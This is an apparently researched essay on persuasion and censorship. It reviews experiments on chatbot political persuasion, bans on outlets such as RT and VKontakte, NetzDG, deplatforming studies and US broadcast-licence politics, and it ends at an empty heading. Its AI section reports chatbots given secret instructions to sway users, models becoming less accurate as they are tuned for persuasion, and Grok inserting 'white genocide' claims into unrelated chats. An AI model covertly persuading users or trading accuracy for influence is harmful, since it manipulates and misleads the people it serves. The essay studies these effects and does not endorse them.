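Whether AI changes anything depends partly on how well it persuades compared with people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and party. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them. When the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time.

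The study is too small to show whether GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had personal facts about the people it was trying to persuade. The original paper claimed that it was, but in September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without those facts was not statistically significant.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder contest, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time for research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each point in their old conversations,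 which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI won largely because it was quick. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate test, it raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. These tests were all in text, and people may find it harder to ignore a canvasser speaking to them in person at their door.

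### What makes a chatbot persuasive, and what it costs

The evidence so far suggests that personalising messages adds little to their persuasive effect, although many people expected the danger to come from personalisation and Khan had classed covert microtargeting with brainwashing. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model information about the user added about 0.4 points on average and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Its result for interactive messages conflicts with the British finding about conversation, which came from a far larger sample. These studies don't settle how persuasive a model could be if it had years of someone's private messages.

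A model's size affected its persuasiveness more than its use of personal data did. Among models with the same later training, those given ten times as much computing power in initial training were about 1.8 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different later training.

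The researchers also tried a technique that needs no access to a large company's models. One model drafts at least a dozen replies, and a second, trained on tens of thousands of earlier persuasive conversations, picks the one most likely to change the user's mind. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, level with one version of GPT-4o. A regulator who watched only the largest companies would therefore miss some persuasive models.

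Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, making models 27 per cent more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values helped less, and some made the model less persuasive. Each additional claim that someone could check added about 0.3 points. Holmes and Brandeis would have found this encouraging, since it seems to show that argument persuades better than manipulation.

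About 81 per cent of claims across the study were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimate that a model with every persuasive setting turned up would move opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

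However, false claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model producing 25 claims in a few minutes makes false ones because it runs out of good ones. If so, developers should be able to make chatbots accurate without making them much less persuasive, which would reduce false claims but not one-sided true ones.

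Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though every model was told to stick to the facts. In their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai highlight the scale of the effects and warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge. A company could therefore give both candidates the same chatbot and instructions and still treat their voters unequally.

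### Paid conversations and ordinary life

Researchers arranged the conversations in all these experiments. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, and most chose to continue. But few people would ordinarily spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a machine that disagrees with them. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more guarded or more obliging. They also heard only one side, while an actual campaign has at least two.

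Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary life. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had four weeks to get used to it, some received a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

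The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted support by about 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about one. The one-point estimate is uncertain, and the true effect could be zero or nearly four points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Participants held more than 92,000 conversations with the secretly instructed chatbot, but 40 per cent of them never saw basic income mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to the home page to encourage discussion of it. Lack of exposure is only part of the explanation, because a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than an argument. Even if the whole effect came from the 60 per cent who did see a mention, it was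 only about 0.057 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

A broadcaster can place persuasion among other content more easily than a chatbot can. German listeners tuned in for concerts and sport, and the government could put a speech on between them. A chatbot user chooses the subject, and a chatbot that keeps changing it looks broken. This happened in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X, started inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting a large effect would have to persuade openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy its customers.

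That conclusion is reasonable for a subject users rarely raise, but less secure for one they raise themselves. In another part of the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend with one assistant. And if one company moved every voter by a single point, it could decide a close referendum, although the chatbot in this experiment was pushing different people in different directions.

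Users started many conversations with chatbots about the American midterm elections of November 2026. About half of American adults use chatbots, and some asked them whom to vote for, as NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported in October. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found that chatbots gave wrong information about voting and recommended candidates. Campaigns also experimented with AI systems that exchange text messages with voters and sometimes try to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

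These reports show that people used AI in this way, but not how many votes it changed. The campaign texts face the same obstacle as the hidden persuasion, since most people can ignore a text. The voters who asked for advice matter more. They raised the subject themselves, they wanted an answer, and many may have had no firm opinion about the lesser offices on a long ballot. Their exchanges with AI were closer to the open conversation that moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations than to the eight weeks that barely moved it, though these voters started without being paid.

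## Whether bans, blocks and removals work

A ban can at most prevent the effect the banned message would have had. Since most broadcasters swayed only a few percent of voters, even a perfect ban on one of them would rarely change who governs. Governments also seldom make clear whether they want fewer people to see the material, fewer people to believe it, or less harm offline. A ban can achieve one of these without the others, but people often cite evidence for one as though it proved another.

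### Newspaper bans in the Weimar Republic

Between 1930 and 1932 the German authorities banned newspapers 284 times. Nazi papers accounted for 99 of the bans and the Communist daily *Rote Fahne* for 77. Officials had already tried a milder measure against Alfred Hugenberg, a nationalist politician who owned newspapers, a news agency and a film company. In December 1929 the Prussian interior ministry stopped supplying three of his Berlin papers with official announcements because of how they attacked the government. Carl Severing, the Social Democratic interior minister, hoped that readers would turn elsewhere. The finance ministry thought this "improbable", and the measures had no measurable effect on readership. Hugenberg got the announcements back in 1932 after going to court.

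Readership was a poor guide to belief. Hugenberg's own party lost about half its vote between 1928 and 1933. In a referendum in the mid-1920s, most of one small German town voted against the advice of its only newspaper.

Some critics of modern speech laws argue that censorship helped the Nazis rise, as Quillette's *Have We Forgotten Weimar?* does. The Nazis gained votes while the state was banning their papers, but that doesn't show how they would have done without the bans. The evidence from radio is better. In 1930, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear broadcasts that excluded the party and attacked it.

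### Ukraine's block on VKontakte

In May 2017 President Petro Poroshenko ordered Ukrainian internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. It had 16 million users in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times (2017). Poroshenko acted through a sanctions decree, without a court ruling on anything that users had posted. Freedom House's *Should Ukraine Drop Sanctions Against Russian Tech Companies?* lists the official reasons as national security, "anti-Ukrainian" propaganda and the safety of Ukrainians' data. The same decree also blocked a search engine, an email service, maps and a taxi service.

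The block was easy and legal to get round. Golovchenko, in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, treated it as a natural experiment. He measured activity by the posts on users' own pages and used Crimea, which Russia had annexed, as a comparison. Activity in Ukraine fell sharply, which shows that a small obstacle puts many people off. Users with strong ties to Russia cut back at least as much as the others, so the block reached the people most likely to sympathise with the propaganda. Golovchenko concludes that convenience mattered more than politics.

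His figures measure how much people posted, not what they believed. A separate analysis of more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles, for NATO's strategic communications centre, found that the number of active users had fallen to about a third. Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019) reports that those who remained had become more closely connected, more radical and more anti-Ukrainian. The block may have hardened their views, but if moderate users left first, the rest would look more extreme on average even if nobody had changed their mind. The same problem affects most studies of people who stay with a banned group.

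### The European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from television, radio and the internet. Member governments adopted the ban as an economic sanction, so no media regulator had to find that a particular programme had broken the law. RT's French company sued, but on 27 July the EU's General Court upheld the ban as a proportionate limit on freedom of expression, relying partly on the international prohibition of propaganda for war.

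An independent court reviewed the ban within five months. But the ban covered everything the outlets might broadcast, true or false, so it targeted the speaker more than any particular act. In an essay on the Irish media regulator's website, Ryan (2025) accuses the court of using European Court of Human Rights case law selectively.

*Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) is the best study of the ban's effects. It uses a language model to classify 677,780 tweets about the war from 146,633 users in seven European countries. It compares how posting changed after the ban among connected and unconnected users, inside and outside the EU. Connected users had interacted with RT or Sputnik, or with somebody who had. The comparison removes any change that affected all connected users or everyone in the EU, such as general anger at the invasion.

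Connected users in the EU posted 21.7 per cent less pro-Russian material than they would have without the ban. Among all EU users the fall was 13.6 per cent, although that figure depends on a simpler comparison between countries. Users who had regularly posted pro-Russian material before the ban posted 14.5 per cent less, rather than filling the gap.

Links to the banned outlets were too rare to explain the decline. Caesmann and colleagues think RT and Sputnik had been supplying other people with each day's stories and arguments. In support, they found that EU users' tweets covered the outlets' five main topics of the day 17 per cent less often. If they are right, banning a broadcaster can affect people who never watched it.

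The study covers only two weeks after the ban, partly because Britain banned the outlets on 18 March and could no longer serve as a comparison. An earlier draft, which examined the slant of users' tweets, found that the effect disappeared within those two weeks. There is therefore good evidence that the ban had an immediate effect, but only weak evidence that the effect lasted.

Over a longer period, the results vary by platform. Fringe communities on Facebook in Western Europe shared less from the banned outlets over the next three months and did not replace them with other pro-Russian media. But they shared more material from alternative platforms, and the proportion of that material that was pro-Russian doubled. On YouTube, comments increased on pro-Kremlin channels that the ban did not cover.

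The outlets also found ways around the ban. Euronews (2022) reported in May that EU users could still see RT and Sputnik articles on social media, and that researchers thought RT was "multiple steps ahead of regulators". RT's German service opened accounts on VKontakte and the video site Odysee, according to ISD's *Banning RT and Sputnik Across Europe*, and its supporters exchanged instructions for evading the block. Conspiracy groups took the ban as proof that elites were hiding the truth. Nazari (2024), in *European Union*, found in June 2024 that sanctioned Russian outlets were still accessible on X, formerly Twitter.

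These gaps show that enforcement was poor, but the ban may still have deterred readers who weren't determined to get around it. It may also have harmed people's views of the EU, which tweet counts don't measure. Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy and told half of them about the ban. Those people rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media 0.09 standard deviations lower than the others did. The result is only marginally significant, and it came mostly from people who placed themselves in the political centre.

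### Fewer attacks without a change of mind

Germany's NetzDG, which threatened large platforms with fines if they mishandled complaints about illegal posts, is a rare case where researchers have measured all three results. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) first scored tweets containing the word "refugee" for toxicity, roughly the share of readers who would find a tweet offensive. After the law took full effect in January 2018, toxicity fell by 19 per cent among the quarter of users who had been most toxic, compared with other users. Among followers of the AfD, it fell by about 5 per cent.

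The study also examined attacks on refugees, using a charity's record of 10,080 incidents. The law should have had most effect in areas where more people followed the AfD on Facebook. Incidents did fall more there, by an extra 1 per cent for each standard deviation increase in followers per head. A second method, comparing Germany with a weighted mix of other countries, suggested about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds each year. The first estimate is more convincing, because places within Germany have more in common than Germany has with other countries, but it is small.

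Attitudes to refugees did not change among active social media users compared with non-users, even among AfD supporters, according to a long-running household survey that followed the same people over time. Instead, the law seems to have made attacks harder to organise, since attacks by several people fell twice as much as attacks by one person. So the state can reduce violence without changing people's opinions, and a survey of opinions would not have shown the benefit.

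Civil society groups that work with the targets of abuse, interviewed for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate*, thought NetzDG had hardly affected how much hate speech people encountered, and that its reporting system did not help the communities concerned. This may be compatible with a moderate fall in average toxicity, which is easy to detect in a large sample of tweets but which someone who receives abuse every day may not notice.

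### Removing the leaders of hate groups

Facebook has tried removing people instead of posts. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six operations in which the company removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Both researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which gave them daily data on 26,359 people in the groups' audiences. The timing of each operation depended on when investigators finished gathering evidence, so the researchers could compare audiences whose leaders had been removed with those whose leaders were still there.

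People in the average audience had been seeing 4.9 hateful items a day, and this fell by nearly half an item. Only part of the drop came from losing the removed leaders' own posts, so the audience did not simply find the same thing elsewhere on Facebook. Those who had seen the least of the organisation beforehand improved most. Those who had seen the most reacted angrily at first, viewing and posting more hateful material, but within two months they too were seeing less.

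### Where the audience goes

Facebook's data can't show what its users did on other sites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities from Reddit, a site of user-run forums, to the replacement websites they set up. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and their own looks for their lack of a partner, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of President Trump.

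In the four months before Reddit banned r/Incels, 18,088 people posted there, and 2,270 posted on its replacement site in the four months after. The_Donald kept a far larger share of its users, with the number posting falling from 80,002 to 38,510, perhaps because its moderators had built and advertised a backup site months in advance. Both communities attracted fewer newcomers. But the few Incels users who moved were so active that the new site collected more posts in four months than the old forum had. The_Donald's users became more hostile and more fixated on their opponents, while the changes among Incels users were mostly not significant.

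Closing a whole platform had a weaker effect. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, and it went offline for about six weeks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels of Americans who had agreed to have their browsing tracked, which covered what they read as well as what they posted. Similar sites were still open, and on a given day Parler's users became 10.9 percentage points more likely to visit another fringe site on a computer and 15.9 points more likely on a phone. Their overall use of fringe sites did not fall significantly.

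Some users post more hate speech after they are banned. In *Banned*, the political scientist Tamar Mitts (2021) tracked almost 30,000 people who had accounts on both Twitter and Gab, a site that removes almost nothing. People whom Twitter suspended then posted more hate speech on Gab, much of it white supremacist. Because she followed the same people before and after, moderate users leaving can't explain the increase. In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) found that users banned from Twitter were more likely to stay on Gettr, another alternative site, than users who still had both accounts.

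Other groups hold together after their accounts are removed. Twitter removed the accounts of the Proud Boys, a violent American far-right group, in August 2018. Zhong and Zhang, in *Subdued but Unbroken* (2025), analysed more than 12 million tweets by about 9,000 of the group's supporters and found their cohesion largely intact a year later. Removing the leaders seems to have led supporters to look for contacts outside the group. This result is less encouraging than that of the Facebook study, but the two studies measured different things, and a network can stay close while its members post less hatred.

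Mitts's 2025 book, *Safe Havens for Hate*, covers 114 militant and hate groups on 67 platforms. According to Olaizola Rosenblat's 2025 review, *Whack-a-Mole No More*, the book shows that groups seek the largest audience they can reach on a platform that tolerates them, rather than simply moving to the one with the fewest rules. They also post milder versions of their message on stricter platforms. When several platforms adopt similar rules, groups find it harder to keep official accounts and rely more on unofficial ones. This suggests that laws covering only the largest companies push extremists towards medium-sized ones. The review's main criticism is that Mitts measured strictness by counting each platform's published rules, which is weak evidence of whether the platform enforced them.

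An alternative site may be busy for reasons other than bans elsewhere. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examined Voat, a rival to Reddit with looser rules, and found that activity there, talk of moving there and anger at Reddit's decisions did not always rise together. Bans can also harm people who were already on the alternative site. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) points out that Voat had ordinary forums on gaming and technology, whose members had joined for reasons unrelated to any ban.

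### How a block on Instagram opened Twitter

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used posts tagged with a location in mainland China to see who kept using it. Those users must have had a virtual private network (VPN), software that hides a user's location and so gets round the national firewall. A summary of the study by Lantern, which makes such software, reports that one VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in one day. About 53 per cent of active users, an estimated 8 to 16 million people, kept using Instagram.

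A VPN that restores one blocked site also opens the others. On the day China blocked Instagram, new Twitter accounts in the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent, though Twitter had been blocked since 2009. Some people who had wanted only to share photographs were soon reading about the protests and following activists. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, and distinguish it from a backlash because it depends on habit and does not require anger about censorship. They do not conclude that censorship usually fails. Nearly half of Instagram's users in China stopped using it, and the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports anti-censorship tools, also describes the firewall as effective most of the time.

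Ukraine's ban probably had a different effect because VKontakte's users could move to Facebook, which was legal and familiar, while Instagram had no close substitute in China. This also helps explain why banning RT did not send millions of Europeans to VPNs. Few people depended on RT for anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

Suppression therefore seems to shrink an audience when most of its members are only mildly interested and a small obstacle puts them off. It moves an audience elsewhere when a similar site is available, especially if the group's leaders have prepared for the move. A group's most active members are the most likely to harden their views, but on Facebook even they calmed down within two months. Suspended users posted more hatred on Gab, where nobody removed the material they went on to find.

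### Casual exposure and lawful speech

Defenders of removal think shrinking the casual audience is enough. Thomas and Wahedi argue that a hate group can still influence people at its edge, while its core is already convinced. Britain First, a British anti-Muslim group, had more than 1.8 million Facebook followers before the company banned it in 2018, and never came close to that number on Gab or Telegram. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) estimates that a year after platforms banned an influencer, Google searches for that person were 63 per cent lower than they would have been without the ban, and views of Wikipedia pages about them were 43 per cent lower. The bans did not apply to Google searches or Wikipedia, so the fall is some evidence against the claim that banned speakers simply take their audience with them,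 though these figures do not include followers on alternative sites.

This argument is fairly strong when the aim is to limit recruitment, but weaker when the danger comes from a few committed people, as with terrorism, because a smaller, angrier group might be more dangerous than a large one. None of these migration studies counted attacks, so we can't tell from them whether a group's size or its anger matters more.

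Critics reply that the benefits are easier to measure than the harms. Toxicity scores measure how offensive a post is, not whether it is illegal. The 19 per cent fall in Germany may therefore include many posts that were rude but legal, and the scoring software is known to be biased against posts in African American English and comments that mention minorities. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that people withdrew from controversial subjects, but refugees and terrorism received less attention after the law, and left-leaning topics received more. Someone worried about immigration could reasonably see that as a political effect. The researchers say that a full assessment would have to include possible damage to free speech, which is harder to measure.

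Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, argues that removal laws endanger equal treatment as well as free expression because they leave private companies to decide what is legal. Müller and Schwarz (2025), two of the NetzDG researchers, accept part of this argument in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*. They want clear, narrow rules based on existing law, and admit that removing posts can distort debate. They suggest that language models could soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. That would keep more of the argument online, but users may find rewriting harder to detect and appeal against than deletion.

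## Whether the powers are later used against critics

Germany's NetzDG apparently reduced attacks on refugees, but even a useful power to remove content stays in force after the people who wrote it leave office. Civil libertarians predict that a later government will use such powers against its critics. This has happened often since the 1920s, in Germany and under American presidents of both parties, though much of the damage came from threats that officials never carried out.

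### The German radio system that the Nazis inherited

Hans Bredow, the official in charge of German radio in the 1920s, hoped it would reunite a country that had just lost a war. He wanted to keep politics off the air to avoid inflaming people further. Private companies ran the regional stations at first. When some stations began to carry news, officials worried that it might stir up revolts, and in 1926 they brought in direct state supervision. The Post Ministry controlled the national corporation that oversaw the regional companies, and censors checked political broadcasts, so most stations kept to entertainment.

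A second reform followed in 1932. In July the government of Franz von Papen issued new guidelines, which Fischer's *Government Guidelines for Radio Broadcasters* (1932) reproduces, and in November it nationalised the regional companies. Radio commissioners now monitored every programme, and the government had a daily slot for its own messages. Less than three months later Hitler became chancellor, and the Nazis needed no new law to put their own speakers on the air. Bredow resigned the day after Hitler took office, according to Tworek's *The Savior of the Nation?* (2015), and the Nazis later imprisoned him.

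Heidi Tworek, a historian of German news, warns modern regulators in *A Lesson From 1930s Germany* (2019) about the risks of state control. She argues that officials who extended state control of radio to defend democracy unintentionally prepared the way for Nazi propaganda. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed in 1933 that Nazi power would have been "inconceivable without the radio and the airplane". Tworek thinks the aeroplane helped the Nazis win power, because Hitler campaigned by air, and radio helped them keep it.

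Accounts differ about who wanted the 1932 reform. Tworek treats the reforms of 1926 and 1932 as one effort by Bredow and his colleagues to save the republic. The editorial note to Fischer's text attributes the 1932 guidelines to Papen's national-conservative politics, and Schirn's *Listening to the most delightful things*, an essay from a Frankfurt art gallery, says it was mainly opponents of the republic who wanted central control. The guidelines support this second account, because Bredow had wanted radio to avoid politics and they directed stations to "form and strengthen the political thinking and will of the listener". Papen governed by presidential decree without a majority in parliament, so he is a poor example of a democrat whose good intentions went wrong. But democrats had created the supervision he extended, and his government misused it before Hitler's did.

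Private ownership would probably not have kept radio out of Nazi hands for long. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, an emergency decree suspended press freedom, and within a few years the Nazis had closed the private newspapers, bought them or forced them to comply. State control of radio mainly let the Nazis take it over sooner, which mattered because they had it for the last competitive election. Adena and colleagues estimate that radio helped the party in that election but had held it back in 1930, so a fair judgement of Weimar's radio policy has to count both effects.

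### The preacher who lost his station

Much of the case against American regulators comes from *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko 2020), an essay that opposes applying the public interest standard to the internet. John Samples and Paul Matzko were both at the Cato Institute, and in the week the essay appeared, Samples joined the board that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions. Most of their facts agree with other accounts, but they leave out some that weaken their case.

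The first example is the Reverend Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister whose Los Angeles radio station, KGEF, had about 600,000 regular listeners. In the late 1920s, Shuler attacked local officials over a huge oil-stock fraud that had gone largely unpunished. The district attorney, Asa Keyes, resigned and later went to prison for taking a bribe. The city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix, also resigned, and the mayor, George Cryer, did not run again in 1929. Cryer sued Shuler for defamation, but the jury found for Shuler.

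Shuler's enemies had another chance when his licence came up for renewal. The Federal Radio Commission held the hearing in Los Angeles instead of Washington, so dozens of his opponents could testify. Nix represented the man who had complained about Shuler, and the commission let him question the witnesses, which was normally its own examiner's job. Shuler had to prove that his broadcasts served the public. The examiner still recommended renewal, because Shuler spoke for only three of the station's 23 hours a week and charities and schools used most of the rest. The commissioners overruled the examiner and refused to renew the licence, complaining that Shuler had caused "political distrust and civic discord" and had offended Catholics. In 1932 a federal appeals court upheld the decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

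According to the appeals court's opinion, though Samples and Matzko do not mention it, Shuler told listeners that he had damaging information about a prominent man, whom he did not name, and would reveal it unless he received a hundred dollars. Several people sent money. That is close to blackmail, which a prosecutor could have charged. The commission instead took his station away, largely for criticising officials, after a hearing where a man he had driven from office acted as prosecutor. It is hard to see this as anything but overreach, however unpleasant Shuler was.

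### Roosevelt and the newspapers

Samples and Matzko think the Mayflower ruling of 1941, which stopped broadcasters from editorialising, was a favour to President Roosevelt. WAAB, the Boston station in the case, belonged to the Yankee Network, which often criticised his New Deal. Their evidence is mainly the timing, which is weak evidence, and the network probably suffered more from a bad rule than from a political plot. WAAB had dropped its editorials in 1938, more than two years before the ruling. The case began when a company owned by a disgruntled former Yankee employee applied for WAAB's frequency, and the FCC turned that company down, partly for misrepresenting facts in its application.

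The evidence that Roosevelt wanted to use the FCC against newspapers is much better. The share of papers endorsing him fell from 41 per cent in 1932 to 25 per cent in 1940. Newspapers were also buying radio stations, and owned a third of them by 1939. During the 1936 campaign his administration privately urged the FCC to refuse or delay licences for several papers that backed his opponents. In December 1940 he asked the chairman, James Lawrence Fly, when the FCC would hold a hearing on newspaper ownership. The White House would disown the idea if Fly got into trouble over it.

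Fly announced the inquiry in March 1941. He told Roosevelt that he had to avoid any appearance of "punitive political considerations towards the press". The FCC held 17 days of hearings and never adopted a rule, but it stopped granting newspapers licences for FM, the new and better-sounding radio band, until it closed the inquiry in January 1944.

A court had already limited what the inquiry could achieve. James Stahlman, a Nashville publisher, refused to testify. In 1942 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered him to appear, but warned that the FCC had no power to bar newspapers as a class from broadcasting.

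There was reason to look into newspapers owning radio stations, whatever Roosevelt's motive, because in many towns the only newspaper owned the only station. The freeze did little practical harm, since it also applied to papers that supported him and wartime shortages stopped nearly all new stations from 1942 anyway. The episode matters because even a rule about ownership appealed to a president who wanted better coverage.

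### Kennedy and right-wing radio

By the early 1960s about a dozen conservative broadcasters had programmes on a hundred or more small stations, and they constantly attacked President Kennedy's policies. In 1963, during the fight over a treaty to ban most nuclear tests, Kennedy appointed a new FCC chairman, William Henry, and told him it was important for stations to "be kept fair". Two months later the FCC announced that it would weigh listeners' complaints when stations renewed their licences.

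The White House then secretly organised a pro-treaty citizens' committee, which demanded airtime from stations that had broadcast criticism of the treaty. An Alabama station offered to sell the committee time. The FCC ruled that a station had to give the time free if the other side said it could not afford to pay. After Kennedy's death, the Democratic National Committee used the same method against broadcasters who supported Barry Goldwater for president. According to Samples and Matzko, it secured some 1,700 free broadcasts in the last weeks of the 1964 campaign.

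The best confirmation of this comes from Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News with no link to the Cato Institute, who interviewed several of the people involved for a 1976 book. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, told him that the strategy was "to challenge and harass the right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. Friendly also found that the Democratic National Committee had supported the work of Fred Cook, whose demand for a right of reply led to the *Red Lion* ruling, though Cook maintained that the complaint was his own idea. The Supreme Court justices who upheld the Fairness Doctrine in 1969 knew nothing of this background. A Senate committee confirmed in 1976 that tax officials had singled out right-wing groups for audits after the White House took an interest.

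Samples and Matzko overstate their case when they write that the FCC enforced the rules in the 1960s "without exception" against stations with conservative programmes, because in 1967 it also applied the Fairness Doctrine to cigarette advertisements and made stations carry anti-smoking messages. Samples and Matzko also call the campaign the most successful government censorship in half a century. Conservative radio did shrink, but the historian Heather Hendershot points out that mainstream conservatives were also distancing themselves from the more extreme broadcasters. The Democrats' complaints were also lawful, since anyone could ask a station for time to reply.

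Only one station lost its licence mainly over the Fairness Doctrine. In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WXUR in Pennsylvania, which the radio preacher Carl McIntire controlled. The penalty was almost as rare as Commissioner Hennock had expected in 1949, but small stations still took the rule seriously. A right-wing preacher paid a few dollars for fifteen minutes, so a single demand for free airtime to reply, or one letter to a lawyer, cost the station more than the programme earned. Hundreds of stations dropped such programmes without any official ordering them to.

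### Nixon and the networks

In October 1969 Jeb Magruder, an aide to President Nixon, noted that the president had asked 21 times for action against unfair network news. Magruder suggested a more targeted approach, in which the White House would monitor programmes and make official complaints through the FCC, whose new chairman, Dean Burch, had led the Republican National Committee. He cited the Kennedy administration as an example, saying it had no qualms about using its power.

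The White House soon found that it hardly needed the complaints to influence the networks. When the retired NBC anchor Chet Huntley called Nixon shallow in an interview, the networks made him apologise. In September 1970 another aide, Charles Colson, met the heads of the networks and reported that they were "very much afraid of us". CBS told him that every administration had asked for better coverage and that Nixon's had been slower to complain than most. Samples and Matzko say the networks then stayed submissive for about a year.

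Nixon's own recordings are stronger evidence than his aides' memos, because aides tend to boast. In September 1972 he told aides that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have "damnable, damnable problems" because its owner had television stations with licences to renew. Within four months several groups, some of which included Nixon's supporters, had challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The FCC eventually renewed both, but the company's share price roughly halved in the meantime. The newspaper needed no licence and kept printing its Watergate stories.

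Competition law served the same purpose. In 1971 Nixon discussed an antitrust case against the networks with Colson and preferred to keep it as a threat if that would improve their coverage more than filing it would. The government sued the following year. This complicates the argument for replacing rules about content with rules about ownership. Judges review antitrust cases far more strictly than licensing decisions, but they can't review a case that officials only threaten in a meeting.

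### What happened after 1987

In 1985 the FCC, under its chairman Mark Fowler, concluded that the Fairness Doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy. Congress voted in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. The FCC abandoned the doctrine that August. Some prominent conservatives, including the campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, had wanted to keep it because they saw it as their only way to answer network news.

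If the doctrine had been silencing broadcasters, they should have become more outspoken once it was gone. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested this in 1997 with data on radio formats. The share of AM stations with a news, talk or public affairs format rose from about 7 per cent in 1987 to about 28 per cent in 1995. The share on FM rose much less. Hazlett and Sosa concluded that the doctrine had reduced such programming.

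Others explain the same figures by changes other than the end of the doctrine. Music listeners had been leaving AM for FM's better sound since the 1970s, so AM stations needed programmes that didn't depend on sound quality. Satellites had made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh, the most successful conservative host, started his national programme in 1988. These changes also explain why formats changed far more on AM than on FM. The doctrine ended for all stations on the same day, so no stations remained under it for comparison.

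People who regret the repeal add that more talk did not mean more points of view. In 2007 two left-leaning groups, the Center for American Progress and Free Press, found that 91 per cent of weekday talk programming on the largest owners' stations was conservative. Both sides can cite that figure. If the doctrine had been holding conservatives back, as Matzko believes, its repeal should have led to a surge of conservative talk. The doctrine's defenders take the figure as proof that the market will not provide balance. Given what happened in the 1960s, the doctrine probably did deter some opinionated programmes, but Hazlett and Sosa's figures can't show how many.

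### The licences of eight ABC stations

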